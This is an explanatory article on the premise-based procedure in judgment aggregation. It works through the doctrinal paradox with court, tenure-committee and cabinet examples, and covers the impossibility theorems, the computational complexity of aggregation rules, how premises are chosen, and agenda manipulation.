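# The premise-based procedure in judgment aggregation

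## Why majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other

The premise-based procedure is a method for settling several logically connected yes-or-no questions as a group. The group divides the questions into premises and conclusions, takes a majority vote on each premise, and deduces the conclusions from the results. The method belongs to judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory (the study of how individual opinions combine into group decisions). Courts, hiring committees and expert panels all face such decisions, since they must usually give people both a verdict and the reasons for it. They need a special procedure because a group that takes a separate majority vote on each question can contradict itself even if none of its members does.

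The standard example comes from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a binding contract existed (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so liability is equivalent to the compound proposition "p and q".

| | Binding contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
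|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's view | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2's view | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3's view | no | yes | no |
| Majority verdict | yes | yes | no |

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives the natural reading of Judge 3's seemingly odd position, which is that there was no contract, but if there had been one, the defendant would have breached it. So no judge has made a logical mistake. Yet the court finds, by two votes to one each time, that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This is the doctrinal paradox, in which a majority accepts each premise but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

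The votes can conflict because a judge accepts liability only if she accepts both p and q, and the majorities for p and q can consist of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for p, and judges 1 and 3 form the majority for q, so only judge 1 accepts liability. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, but they may share only one. On a nine-judge court, five judges could accept p and five accept q with only one judge accepting both, and liability would then fail by eight votes to one.

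The case is artificial, but the table contains everything the theory needs. Real US contract law is more complicated, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, and the genuine cases that Kornhauser and Sager studied are too intricate for the clash to stand out.

### The basic terms

The agenda is the set of propositions to be judged and their negations. The court's agenda has six propositions: p, not p, q, not q, "p and q", and "not (p and q)". A judgment set is the part of the agenda that a group member, or the group as a whole, accepts. For example, judge 3's judgment set is {not p, q, not (p and q)}. A profile is the list of all the group members' judgment sets, so the first three rows of the table are a profile.

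A judgment set is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every item on the agenda. A judge who declined to say whether there was a breach would have an incomplete set. A set is consistent if all its members can be true together. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss (2016) uses the court's majority verdicts to show that a set can be complete but inconsistent. The set {p, q, not (p and q)} is complete and does not contain any proposition together with its negation. Yet its three members cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

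With three consistent judges, majority voting leads to a contradiction in six of the 64 possible profiles. Each judge has four complete judgment sets to choose from, because the answers on p and q fix the answer on liability, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The six contradictory ones are the different ways to assign the three rows of the table to the three judges. We can infer little from this count about how often real courts reach contradictions, because real judges don't pick their opinions at random.

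### From the courtroom to a general problem

Kornhauser and Sager arrived at the paradox through a complaint, made in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), that theories of adjudication treat judging as a solitary act, although appellate judges nearly always sit in panels. They also distinguished aggregating preferences from aggregating judgments. If a parent lets three children vote between the movies and miniature golf, no child can be wrong. But whether one jockey improperly cut off another has a correct answer, so if three racing stewards vote on it, a steward has a reason to think again when the others disagree.

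Near its end, that article describes a criminal appeal. The defendant asks the court to reverse a conviction on two grounds, a coerced confession and improper jury selection, either of which would be enough. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the panel votes on each ground separately, it rejects both by two to one and upholds the conviction, even though two of the three judges, deciding alone, would have reversed it.

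Mongin traces the term "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and denies that the 1986 article contains the paradox. This denial seems too strong, because the criminal appeal in the 1986 article is the contract case with "or" in place of "and". Swapping yes and no throughout one table produces the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Poisson had already described a problem with the same structure in 1837, as did the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The closest precedent is the voting paradox that Condorcet discovered in 1785, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Endriss shows how to rewrite it as a problem about judgments. Suppose Ann ranks three options a, b, c, Bob ranks them c, a, b, and Chloé ranks them b, c, a. Ask each whether a beats b, whether b beats c, and whether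 a beats c. Ann answers yes, yes, yes; Bob answers yes, no, no; and Chloé answers no, yes, no, which are the same as the rows of the judges' table.

The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the law. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) imagines employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, and who agree to do so if the danger is serious and the measure effective. They can end up in the judges' position without any legal doctrine, because the problem can arise in any group that decides on the basis of reasons. Pettit therefore renamed it the discursive dilemma. It is a dilemma because the group must either follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or ensure consistency and sometimes overrule a majority.

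Most later writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin prefers to keep them apart. The doctrinal paradox, as the legal literature describes it, is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict, one working from the issues and the other from the case as a whole. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the full set of majority verdicts. In the court's case, either one occurs exactly when the other does. But the discursive dilemma was easier to generalise, because a contradiction can be described without sorting propositions into premises and conclusions.

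### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a very large family of rules fails in the same way as majority voting. They considered any rule that turns a profile into a judgment set for the group, and imposed three conditions on it.

The first, universal domain, requires the rule to work for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, which in the court's case means all 64. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if members swap judgment sets with one another, so that no judge's opinion carries special weight. The last condition, systematicity, requires the group to treat any two propositions alike if the same members accept both, and to apply the same standard from one profile to the next. For a group of two or more members whose agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and their negations, no rule that meets these three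 conditions always produces a complete and consistent judgment set. (List and Pettit define consistency more weakly, as never accepting a proposition along with its negation, and add a separate requirement that the group accept whatever follows from what it already accepts. Together the two come to consistency in the sense used here.)

The proof needs little more than the judges' table. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the court's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, and that the same number must give the same verdict for every proposition. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not (p and q)", so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept their opposites, "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction.

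The same contradiction can arise in larger courts. When the number of judges is odd, List and Pettit add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both, so p, q and the negation of "p and q" still receive equal numbers of votes. When the number is even, they construct a tie between "p and q" and its negation, so the court must accept both or neither.

This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold doesn't help. If the court accepts whatever at least two-thirds of the judges accept, two of the three judges are still enough, and the same contradiction results. If the court requires unanimity, it avoids contradiction but gives up completeness. The judges don't agree unanimously on anything in the table, so the court has no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. Even always siding with the minority fails, because the court would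 deny both the contract and the breach but hold the defendant liable.

### Giving up independence

One of the requirements must be dropped, and List and Pettit go through the options. A group could hope that the combinations of judgments that lead to contradictions won't arise. Majority voting gives consistent results for any odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The three judges cannot line up this way, because each of them is alone against the other two on some proposition, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line. Discussion may bring people's opinions closer to such an order, but a court can't count on it.

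The group could also abandon anonymity and let one member decide, but then it would no longer be aggregating its members' judgments. Giving up completeness, which means leaving some questions undecided, works in theory, but List and Pettit expect that a group that acts only on broad agreement will mostly fail to act. Giving up consistency would allow the contradictions the group is trying to avoid.

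That leaves systematicity, which combines neutrality and independence. Neutrality requires the group to treat all propositions alike. Independence requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on the members' verdicts on that proposition. Mongin thinks systematicity has no normative standing but finds independence much easier to defend, so a natural question is whether a group could keep independence and drop only neutrality.

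The court can avoid contradictions on this agenda by accepting p only if every judge does, accepting "not p" otherwise, and treating q and "p and q" the same way. The result is always complete and consistent, and each verdict depends only on the votes on that proposition. But any single judge can then block any finding in the plaintiff's favour. In the running case, the court would declare that there was no contract, although two of its three judges think there was.

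Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that on richer agendas, only a dictatorship always gives complete and consistent results while satisfying universal domain, independence and unanimity preservation (the group accepts whatever every member accepts). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the court's six-member agenda among these richer ones. This is wrong, because the veto rule just described meets all these conditions on that agenda without being a dictatorship. The agenda does become rich enough if the judges also vote on the legal doctrine itself, which is that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and a breach.

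So the demand to relax is independence, which requires the group to decide each question only from the votes on that question. Votes on connected questions carry information about one another, and under independence the group cannot use it. Compare the judges' table with a second court in which judge 1 again says yes to both premises, while judges 2 and 3 say no to both. The votes on liability are yes, no, no in both courts, but a majority accepts each premise in the first court and rejects each in the second. Independence requires the two courts to reach the same verdict on liability despite this difference.

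Under the premise-based procedure, the two courts reach different verdicts. Each court votes on p and on q and deduces the rest, without counting the judges' own votes on liability. The first court therefore holds the defendant liable and the second does not. The argument for this procedure is that the court's decision then rests on the kind of reasons the law allows, as each judge's own decision does. The procedure gives up independence, but similar impossibility results still apply when the premises are themselves logically connected.

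Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the court reports no vote on the contract or the breach. In the running case, the defendant wins by two to one, and the verdict follows from what each judge would have decided alone. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) reprints the table with "Y / N" in the court's box for liability, Y for the premise-based procedure and N for the conclusion-based one. How a court should choose between the two procedures is a separate legal dispute.

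The conclusion-based procedure departs from independence only some of the time. If a majority votes for liability, p and q follow, and a court that draws this inference lets a vote on one proposition settle two others. If a majority votes against liability, it follows only that there was no contract or no breach, or that there was neither. The premises stay undecided, so the court's judgment set is incomplete. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) leave the procedure out of their analysis in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* for this reason. The gap also matters in practice, because a court that rules for the defendant in this way has no collective answer if the parties ask whether they ever had a contract.

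## How the procedure works, step by step

For a group with an odd number of members, Endriss and colleagues define the premise-based procedure in two lines, given here in slightly simplified notation:

Δ = {φ ∈ Φᵖ : N(φ) ≥ (n + 1)/2}

PBP(J) = Δ ∪ {φ ∈ Φᶜ : Δ ⊨ φ}

The first line defines Δ (delta) as the set of winning premises. The second line adds the conclusions that follow from Δ to give PBP(J), the group's judgment set. The table explains the symbols and gives their values for the three judges in the contract case.

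| Symbol | Meaning | In the judges' case |
|---|---|---|
| J | the profile | the three judges' judgment sets |
| n | the number of members | 3 |
| Φᵖ | the premises and their negations | p, not p, q, not q |
| Φᶜ | the conclusions and their negations | "p and q", "not (p and q)" |
| φ ∈ Φᵖ | φ is any one of the premises or their negations | for example, p |
| N(φ) | the number of members who accept φ | 2 for p, 1 for "not p", 2 for q, 1 for "not q" |
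| (n + 1)/2 | the smallest possible majority | 2 |
| Δ | the set of winning premises | {p, q} |
| Δ ⊨ φ | Δ entails φ: φ is true whenever everything in Δ is true | {p, q} entails "p and q" |
| ∪ | puts two sets together | {p, q} and {"p and q"} make {p, q, "p and q"} |

So the court holds the defendant liable, and the judges could leave liability off the ballot without changing the verdict.

A premise can be a compound proposition. *Judgment Aggregation: (Im)possibility Theorems* (Dietrich 2006) describes a cabinet that must decide whether to raise spending on education (b). Its premises are that the country can afford a budget deficit (a) and that, if it can, spending on education should rise ("if a then b"). A third of the cabinet accepts both premises, a third accepts only a, and a third accepts only the conditional. Each premise gets two-thirds of the votes, and together they entail b,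 so the cabinet raises spending although two-thirds of its members oppose it.

Sometimes the winning premises entail neither a conclusion nor its negation. If the cabinet decided that it could not afford a deficit but still accepted the conditional, nothing would follow about education spending, which might or might not be justified on other grounds. Under the formula above, the cabinet's judgment set would be incomplete. For such cases, Slavkovik defines the procedure to give every complete and consistent judgment set that contains the winning premises. The cabinet would get two, one with b and one with "not b", and would need some further way to choose between them. The judges never face this problem, because any pair of answers on p and q settles "p and q".

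### Ties

In a group with an even number of members, a premise and its negation can each receive half the votes, and the formula then puts neither in Δ. On a four-judge court, for example, (n + 1)/2 is 2.5, so a premise needs three votes. If the judges split two to two on whether there was a contract, the court reaches no judgment on that premise. It can still decide liability if it finds by three to one that there was no breach, because "not q" entails that the defendant is not liable. If it finds that there was a breach, liability is also undecided.

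Dietrich settles ties with a convention that works for groups of any size. The group accepts a premise if more members accept it than reject it, and in a tie it accepts the negated proposition. The four judges who split evenly on whether there was a contract therefore find that there was none, and the defendant is not liable.

The convention gives the group an answer on every premise, but that answer can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the four judges split evenly over whether a contract is valid. If they are asked "Is the contract valid?", they find that it is not valid. If they are asked "Is the contract void?", they find that it is not void, which favors the plaintiff. A group that adopts the convention should therefore decide beforehand which side ought to lose a tie, and word its premises accordingly.

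### A tenure committee

Academic appointments suit the procedure because their criteria are usually explicit. In *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation*, Grossi uses the example of a hiring committee that wants a good researcher who is also a good teacher. Suppose a five-member committee applies the same two criteria to a tenure case, and the university also offers a teaching-only contract to candidates who are good at teaching but not at research. The premises are "good research" (p) and "good teaching" (q), from which the committee deduces whether to grant tenure and whether to offer the teaching-only contract.

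| | Good research (p) | Good teaching (q) | Tenure (p and q) | Teaching-only contract (q and not p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 5 | no | no | no | no |
| Votes in favour | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Premise-based verdict | yes | yes | yes | no |

The committee accepts each premise by three votes to two, so Δ is {p, q}. This set entails that the candidate meets the conditions for tenure and does not meet those for the teaching-only contract. The committee grants tenure, although only members 1 and 2 think the candidate deserves it.

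Strictly speaking, "the candidate gets tenure" and "the candidate is good at research and at teaching" are separate propositions, connected by a university rule. Slavkovik writes this rule as a constraint that everyone takes as given, here "tenure if and only if p and q". The group then deduces its conclusions from the winning premises and the constraint. The result is the same as if the conclusion were "p and q".

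If member 3 changes her mind about the candidate's research, that premise loses by three to two and Δ becomes {not p, q}. Both conclusions flip, so the committee refuses tenure and offers the teaching-only contract. Only member 4 agrees with this outcome. Members 1 and 2 still want to grant tenure, and members 3 and 5 want to offer nothing.

Whatever the votes, the committee can't offer both positions, because it deduces both conclusions from the same findings, and a candidate can't be both good and not good at research. Direct votes on the two conclusions, however, can deny a candidate both positions even when most members think the candidate qualifies for one of them. With the votes in the table, tenure loses by three to two and the contract by four to one. Yet three of the five members think the candidate teaches well, and under the university's rules anyone who teaches well qualifies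 for one position or the other. Those three members split their votes, two for tenure and one for the contract, so neither position gets a majority.

### When one premise is enough

The reverse of the tenure case can occur when the conclusion needs only one of the premises. Suppose a department gives an award for outstanding research (p) or outstanding teaching (q), and its three members split as the judges did in Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal: one accepts only p, another accepts only q, and the last accepts neither. A majority rejects each premise, so Δ is {not p, not q}, which entails "not (p or q)". The department refuses the award, although two of the three members would have granted it.

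Compared with a direct vote, the procedure can make tenure easier to win and the award harder. A member who accepts "p and q" also accepts p and accepts q, so a majority for tenure guarantees a majority for each premise. The tenure committee therefore grants tenure whenever a direct vote would, and sometimes when a direct vote would not. If either p or q wins a majority, everyone in that majority also accepts "p or q", so the award passes under the procedure only if it would also pass a direct vote, and it sometimes fails when a direct vote would pass it.

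### Computing the result

Anyone can work out the result in these examples by hand. With many premises and complicated conclusions, a group would want a computer, and it then matters how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

Endriss and colleagues studied a version of the procedure in which the premises are the atomic propositions (those without "and", "or", "not" or "if") and their negations. Every atomic proposition in a conclusion must also be on the agenda. With an odd number of members, these assumptions are enough to make the result consistent and complete. A computer counts the votes on each premise, which gives every atomic proposition a yes or a no. It then puts these answers into each conclusion and works outwards from the innermost part. Suppose a conclusion is "(p and not q) or r", and the group accepted p and q but rejected r. Then "not q" is false,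 so "p and not q" is false, and since r is also false, the whole conclusion is false.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists usually consider a problem easy if it can be solved in polynomial time. A nine-member committee with 20 premises has 180 votes to count. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers to the 20 questions, but the committee has to evaluate its conclusions only for the one that won.

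Checking the ballots is easy for the same reason. A member's answers on the atomic propositions fix her answers on everything else, so a computer can check in the same way whether her full judgment set is consistent. (Finding out whether she could gain by misreporting her views is much harder.)

Compound premises can make the deduction harder because they may leave some atomic propositions undecided. The group must then check whether any combination of answers makes all the winning premises true and the conclusion false. No known method does this quickly in every case. The problem is mostly theoretical, though. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) points out that nearly all the literature on applications of the procedure deals with conclusions that are conjunctions of premises, like the tenure case, and for these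 the deduction is trivial.

### Minimising disagreement instead

A group can also avoid contradictions without dividing its agenda into premises and conclusions. Under the distance-based rule, also known as the Kemeny rule, it adopts the consistent and complete judgment set with the smallest total distance from its members' judgment sets. The distance between two sets is the number of questions they answer differently. If the majority verdicts are consistent, the group adopts them.

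In the judges' case the rule gives a three-way tie. Accepting both premises and liability matches judge 1 on every question and differs from each of the other two judges on two questions, for a total of four disagreements. The judgment sets of judges 2 and 3 also have totals of four. The only other consistent possibility, rejecting everything, has a total of five. The court would need a tie-breaking rule to choose among the three judges' opinions.

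Endriss, de Haan and colleagues describe eleven technicians examining a broken system with four components. The technicians know that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is faulty, or components 2 and 4 are both faulty. Three technicians blame only component 1, three blame only component 3, one blames components 3 and 4, and four blame components 2 and 4. For each component, a majority thinks that it works, so majority voting would find no fault in the system. Taking the four components as premises doesn't help, because the majority verdicts on the premises already contradict what the technicians know. The distance-based rule selects the verdict that only component 3 is faulty, which has a total distance of 19 from the technicians' judgments, compared with 20 for blaming components 2 and 4 and 21 for blaming only component 1.

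Under this rule, the winner is hard to find when the agenda is large. Endriss (2022), in *Computational Social Choice 2022*, describes the naive method of going through every combination of answers, discarding the inconsistent ones, measuring how well each of the rest agrees with the members, and keeping the best. With 30 questions there are more than a billion combinations, and checking even one for consistency can be hard.

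Better methods exist, but Endriss and colleagues proved that the problem is "complete for parallel access to NP". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to fill in. Another such problem is whether some consistent judgment set has a total distance of at most a given number K from the members' sets. Given such a set and a way of making all its propositions true, a computer can quickly check that the set is consistent and add up the distances.

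A problem belongs to the class "parallel access to NP" if an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of a device that instantly answers any question in NP, sending all its questions in one batch before seeing any of the answers. In the technicians' problem, eleven people answer four questions, so they can disagree with a proposed result at most 44 times. For every K from 0 to 44, the computer asks whether some consistent set has a total distance of at most K. In the same batch, it asks for every K whether some such set also includes the judgment that component 3 is faulty. The smallest K with a yes to the first question is 19, so the answer to the second question for K = 19 shows whether a winning set includes that judgment. If the computer could wait for each answer before asking the next question, it could find the smallest total by repeatedly halving the range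 of possible totals, and it would need only seven questions in all. In general, one large batch and a small number of successive questions are equally powerful.

"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Since the class includes all of NP, a polynomial-time method for the distance-based rule would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. No one has proved whether P equals NP, but most computer scientists expect that it does not.

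The hardness proof starts from elections in which voters rank candidates and the Kemeny rule selects the ranking that disagrees with theirs on the fewest pairs. Endriss and colleagues turn each voter's ranking into one member's judgment set, with a question for every pair of candidates about which ranks higher. Madarasi (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that finding the winner of such an election is complete for parallel access to NP even with three voters. By the same translation, the distance-based rule is just as hard for a group of three. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of connected questions and remains even when the group is small.

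These results describe the worst case, and computers can often do better in practice. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) uses programs that satisfy every compulsory condition while breaking optional ones with the lowest total weight. Consistency is compulsory, and each majority verdict is optional, with a weight equal to its winning margin. The technicians voted 8 to 3 that component 1 works, 7 to 4 that component 2 works, 7 to 4 that component 3 works, and 6 to 5 that component 4 works. Blaming component 1 therefore has a weight of 5, blaming component 3 has a weight of 3, and blaming components 2 and 4 together has a weight of 3 + 1 = 4, so component 3 is judged faulty. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo) reports tests on real-world preference data in which programs of this kind handled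 much larger problems than an earlier general-purpose method could. A three-judge court doesn't need such a program, since it has only four consistent judgment sets to compare.

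## Choosing which propositions count as premises

The formula for the premise-based procedure works with any list of premises, so someone has to choose the list before the group votes. Dietrich gave the procedure its general form in 2006 but left open how to choose the premises, which he called a practically important question. The proposed criteria select the same premises in simple cases like the contract dispute. In other cases they can select different premises, and the choice of criterion can then determine the group's verdict.

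### Atomic propositions

The most mechanical criterion is to take the atomic propositions as premises. Anyone can apply it without understanding the subject, and it makes the deduction fast. Mongin supported it by questioning why a group deciding on "a or b" should look only at what members think of "a or b" and ignore what they think of a and of b.

Dietrich and Mongin (2007), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, share this doubt but reject the criterion. Their example is a group deciding whether smoking is harmful (a), whether to ban it in public places (b), and whether to ban it if it is harmful ("if a then b"). The natural premises are a and "if a then b", and the conclusion is b. These premises leave out an atomic proposition, b, and include a compound one, "if a then b".

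The two criteria can give opposite decisions. Suppose a group of three is deciding whether smoking is harmful (a) and whether to ban it (b). The first member thinks that smoking is harmful and wants a ban. The second thinks that it is harmful but opposes a ban. The third thinks that it is harmless and opposes a ban, but would want one if it were harmful. If the premises are a and "if a then b", the group accepts both by two to one and bans smoking. If the premises are the atomic propositions a and b, the group finds that smoking is harmful but votes against the ban. It must then reject "if a then b", although two of its three members accept it. The group has voted directly on its decision and deduced its principle from the result, which is the reverse of what the procedure should do if its purpose is to base decisions on reasons.

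### Reasons and relevance

The published version of *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin 2010) describes a pattern that suits law and politics better. The conclusions are decisions, such as "the defendant owes compensation", which commits the court to act. The premises are the reasons for or against those decisions and the if-then rules that connect reasons to decisions. "The defendant broke the contract" is a premise because the court can accept it without yet committing itself to act.

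Judges rarely have to choose the premises themselves, because legal doctrine names the elements of each claim. In a contract case, they vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached because the law makes liability depend on those questions.

Dietrich (2015) turns the idea into a general condition in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*. Once it is specified which propositions are relevant to which, the group's verdict on a proposition may depend only on the members' judgments on the propositions relevant to it. If every proposition is relevant only to itself, this is ordinary independence. In the contract case, p and q are each relevant to themselves and to "p and q", so the premise-based procedure meets the condition. Dietrich also requires that the answers on the relevant propositions always settle the proposition in question.

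Relevance can mean several things, including belonging to the same topic. When it means "is a reason for or against", Dietrich rules out circles, so two propositions can't each be a reason for the other. Reasons can themselves have reasons, and the group votes on the most basic ones, then uses the results to decide the propositions they bear on.

When propositions form several levels, a court has to decide which level to use as premises. Suppose a contract requires an offer and an acceptance. Judge 1 finds both, judge 2 finds only an offer, and judge 3 finds only an acceptance. If they vote on whether there was a contract, they decide two to one that there wasn't. If they vote separately on the offer and the acceptance, they find each by two to one and deduce that there was a contract. Contract doctrine recognises all three questions, so the judges can't tell from a list of legal elements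 which ones to vote on.

Dietrich's condition doesn't determine which propositions count as premises either, because the group has to supply the relevance relation. The condition is useful to a group that already knows which propositions are reasons for which, but much less useful if the members disagree about this.

### Should the group vote on the rule?

All three judges in the contract case accept the "if and only if" doctrine that links contract and breach to liability. The court can treat the doctrine as fixed or make it a third premise. According to Dietrich and Mongin, legal theory would suggest counting it as a premise only if the court takes a vote on it. The choice makes no difference here, since the judges would vote unanimously.

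But judges sometimes disagree about the law, and in Britain and the United States the common law lets them revise a doctrine in light of the case before them. Dietrich and Mongin therefore think that a court could reasonably vote only on contract and breach, then fit its view of the doctrine to the case. The drawback is that the premises would no longer determine whether the defendant is liable.

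It would be stranger for the court to vote on contract, breach and liability and deduce the doctrine from the results. This list of premises passes the formal tests, because the three are logically independent while the doctrine is still open, and together they settle everything on the agenda. But it leads to an absurd result in the running case. Majorities accept the contract and the breach but reject liability, so the court would have to reject a doctrine that all three judges accept.

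Voting on the doctrine as a premise creates its own problem if the court rejects the doctrine. In ordinary propositional logic, "x if and only if y" is false exactly when one side is true and the other false. Suppose the court rejects the doctrine and also finds that there was no contract. "Contract and breach" is then false, so "the defendant is liable" must be true, and the defendant has to pay even though the court found no contract.

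No lawyer would reason like this. Dietrich and Mongin prefer to read the doctrine as a claim about legal obligation, or about what would follow if its conditions were met. On either reading, a court can reject the doctrine without deciding whether there is liability, which avoids the absurd verdict. But the court still has to decide what the law is before it can decide the case.

### The same judges, a different verdict

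Even with the doctrine fixed, logic alone doesn't determine that p and q are the premises. The proposition "p if and only if q" means that there was both a contract and a breach, or neither. Judge 1 accepts it. Judges 2 and 3 reject it, because each accepts only one of p and q. Suppose the court takes p and "p if and only if q" as its premises. It accepts the first by two to one and rejects the second by two to one. These two judgments imply that there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant is not liable.

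| Premises | Majority verdicts | What the court deduces | Judge with the same opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| p; q | yes; yes | liable | Judge 1 |
| p; "p if and only if q" | yes; no | contract but no breach, not liable | Judge 2 |
| q; "p if and only if q" | yes; no | breach but no contract, not liable | Judge 3 |

In each row, the premises are logically independent and settle every question on the agenda. No other pair of propositions meets both conditions, apart from variants such as "not p" in place of p. Whoever chooses the premises therefore decides which judge's opinion the court adopts.

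The choice of premises affects the result in 24 of the 64 possible profiles, not only in the example. In these 24, the three judges hold three different opinions, and each pair of premises yields a different judge's opinion. In 18 of these 24, the choice also changes the verdict on liability. In the remaining 40 profiles, at least two judges agree on everything, and every pair of premises yields their shared opinion.

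A lawyer would immediately reject "p if and only if q" as a premise, and with good reason, because nothing in contract law depends on it. A group without an established doctrine has no similar grounds for rejecting it.

*Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) gives an example where the odd-looking premise is natural. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. The motions included moving the parliament, moving the seat of government, and keeping the two in the same city. Cariani and colleagues imagine a committee of three that must place each institution in Bonn or Berlin. One member wants to move both, another only the parliament, and the third only the government.

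If the premises are moving the parliament and moving the government, each passes by two to one and both institutions go to Berlin. If the premises are moving the parliament and keeping the institutions together, the committee approves the first and rejects the second, so the parliament goes alone. If the premises are moving the government and keeping the institutions together, the government goes alone. The members' opinions are the same in all three cases, and Cariani and colleagues see no reason to prefer any of the three sets of premises.

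The example is also a problem for the atomic criterion, because which propositions are atomic depends on the language the committee chooses, not on anything about Bonn or Berlin. The committee could write "the two institutions should be in the same city" as a single letter, which would make "the government should move" the compound proposition.

### Rules that ignore the choice of language

A group could look for a rule that gives the same result in every language, which Cariani and colleagues call a translation invariant rule. They took the idea from a debate in the philosophy of science about how to measure which of two false theories is closer to the truth. In 1974 David Miller objected to one proposed measure because its values changed when the same theories were restated in a different vocabulary.

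Cariani and colleagues proved that a translation-invariant rule must group members with identical judgment sets into camps and adopt one camp's judgment set, choosing the camp solely on the basis of who belongs to which. For example, it could choose the largest camp and break ties in favor of the tied camp that contains the member listed first. The proof requires at least three atomic propositions for a group of three to six members, and at least four for a group of seven to fourteen.

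This is a serious drawback. If no two members agree on every question, each camp has one member, and the rule can break the tie only by who the members are, which violates anonymity. The rule also ignores near-agreement. Two members who differ on one question out of twenty are in separate camps, as are two who differ on all twenty. The group can restore anonymity by leaving ties unresolved, but then a committee split evenly among three camps reaches no decision.

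### Agenda manipulation

An agenda setter can exploit the choice of premises. Suppose the cabinet from the previous section had planned to vote on whether the country can afford a deficit (a) and whether to raise spending on education (b). It would have accepted a and rejected b, each by a two-thirds majority. Dietrich imagines an agenda setter who wants the extra spending and replaces b with "if a then b". The cabinet accepts both premises, so the spending goes ahead.

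Other ministers could object that the new questions might not have settled the matter. The agenda setter can answer this by asking about a and "a if and only if b" instead, since any pair of answers settles b. A third of the ministers accept both a and b and a third reject both, so "a if and only if b" passes by two-thirds. Proposition a also passes by two-thirds, so the spending still goes ahead.

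Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives a similar example. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to predict inflation, but most members expect none. Instead of asking about inflation, the chair asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. Different majorities say yes to each question, and the two answers together imply inflation.

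The premise-based procedure limits agenda manipulation but doesn't prevent it. Once the group has fixed its premises, nobody can change a verdict by adding or removing conclusions, because the votes on conclusions don't count. To change a verdict, the agenda setter has to influence which propositions count as premises.

### Why immunity leads to dictatorship

Dietrich worked out which conditions on a rule stop these manoeuvres. Ordinary independence stops an agenda setter from reversing the verdict on a proposition by adding or removing other propositions. But it doesn't stop them from replacing b with "a if and only if b", because b is then no longer on the agenda.

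Dietrich requires independence on states of the world to stop replacements that put the same decision in different words. A state of the world describes the matter as completely as the agenda allows. The cabinet has four: both a and b, only a, only b, and neither. Independence means that whether the group accepts a state may depend only on which members accept it. Dietrich needs strong independence to stop every form of agenda manipulation. This extends the same requirement to every proposition that the agenda settles, however complex.

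On any agenda with at least two genuinely different questions, a dictatorship is the only kind of rule that satisfies either condition, works for every profile, always gives a complete and consistent result, and doesn't give the same result for all profiles.

To see why, suppose a cabinet of three ministers is choosing among the four states, A, B, C and D, and adopts any state that all three accept. The cabinet must then always reject a state that no minister accepts. It rejects such a state when all three ministers accept another one, and independence requires it to do the same whenever no minister accepts that state.

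Now suppose minister 1 accepts A, minister 2 accepts B and minister 3 accepts C. The cabinet can't adopt D, so it adopts one of the other three, say A. So minister 2's support alone is not enough for B, and minister 3's alone is not enough for C. If minister 1 switches to D, B and C have the same supporters as before, so the cabinet still rejects them. A has no supporters left, so the cabinet must adopt D. Repeating the argument with other combinations shows that the cabinet always follows minister 1.

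Dietrich (2016) considers a weaker protection, basic agenda-insensitivity, which requires a proposition that appears on two agendas to get the same verdict on both. This condition requires independence, so together with unanimity preservation it leads to dictatorship on the richer agendas described earlier. The court's six-member agenda is not one of these, so the veto rule from the first section can still be used there.

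Focal agenda-insensitivity protects only propositions that every member accepts, including those that follow from their judgments but are not on the agenda. Dietrich proved that, given a mild unanimity condition, this requirement amounts to always adopting some member's judgment set. The veto rule violates it. In the running case, the rule denies both the contract and the breach, although every judge thinks there was at least one. A judge could get the court to accept "p or q" unanimously by putting it on the agenda.

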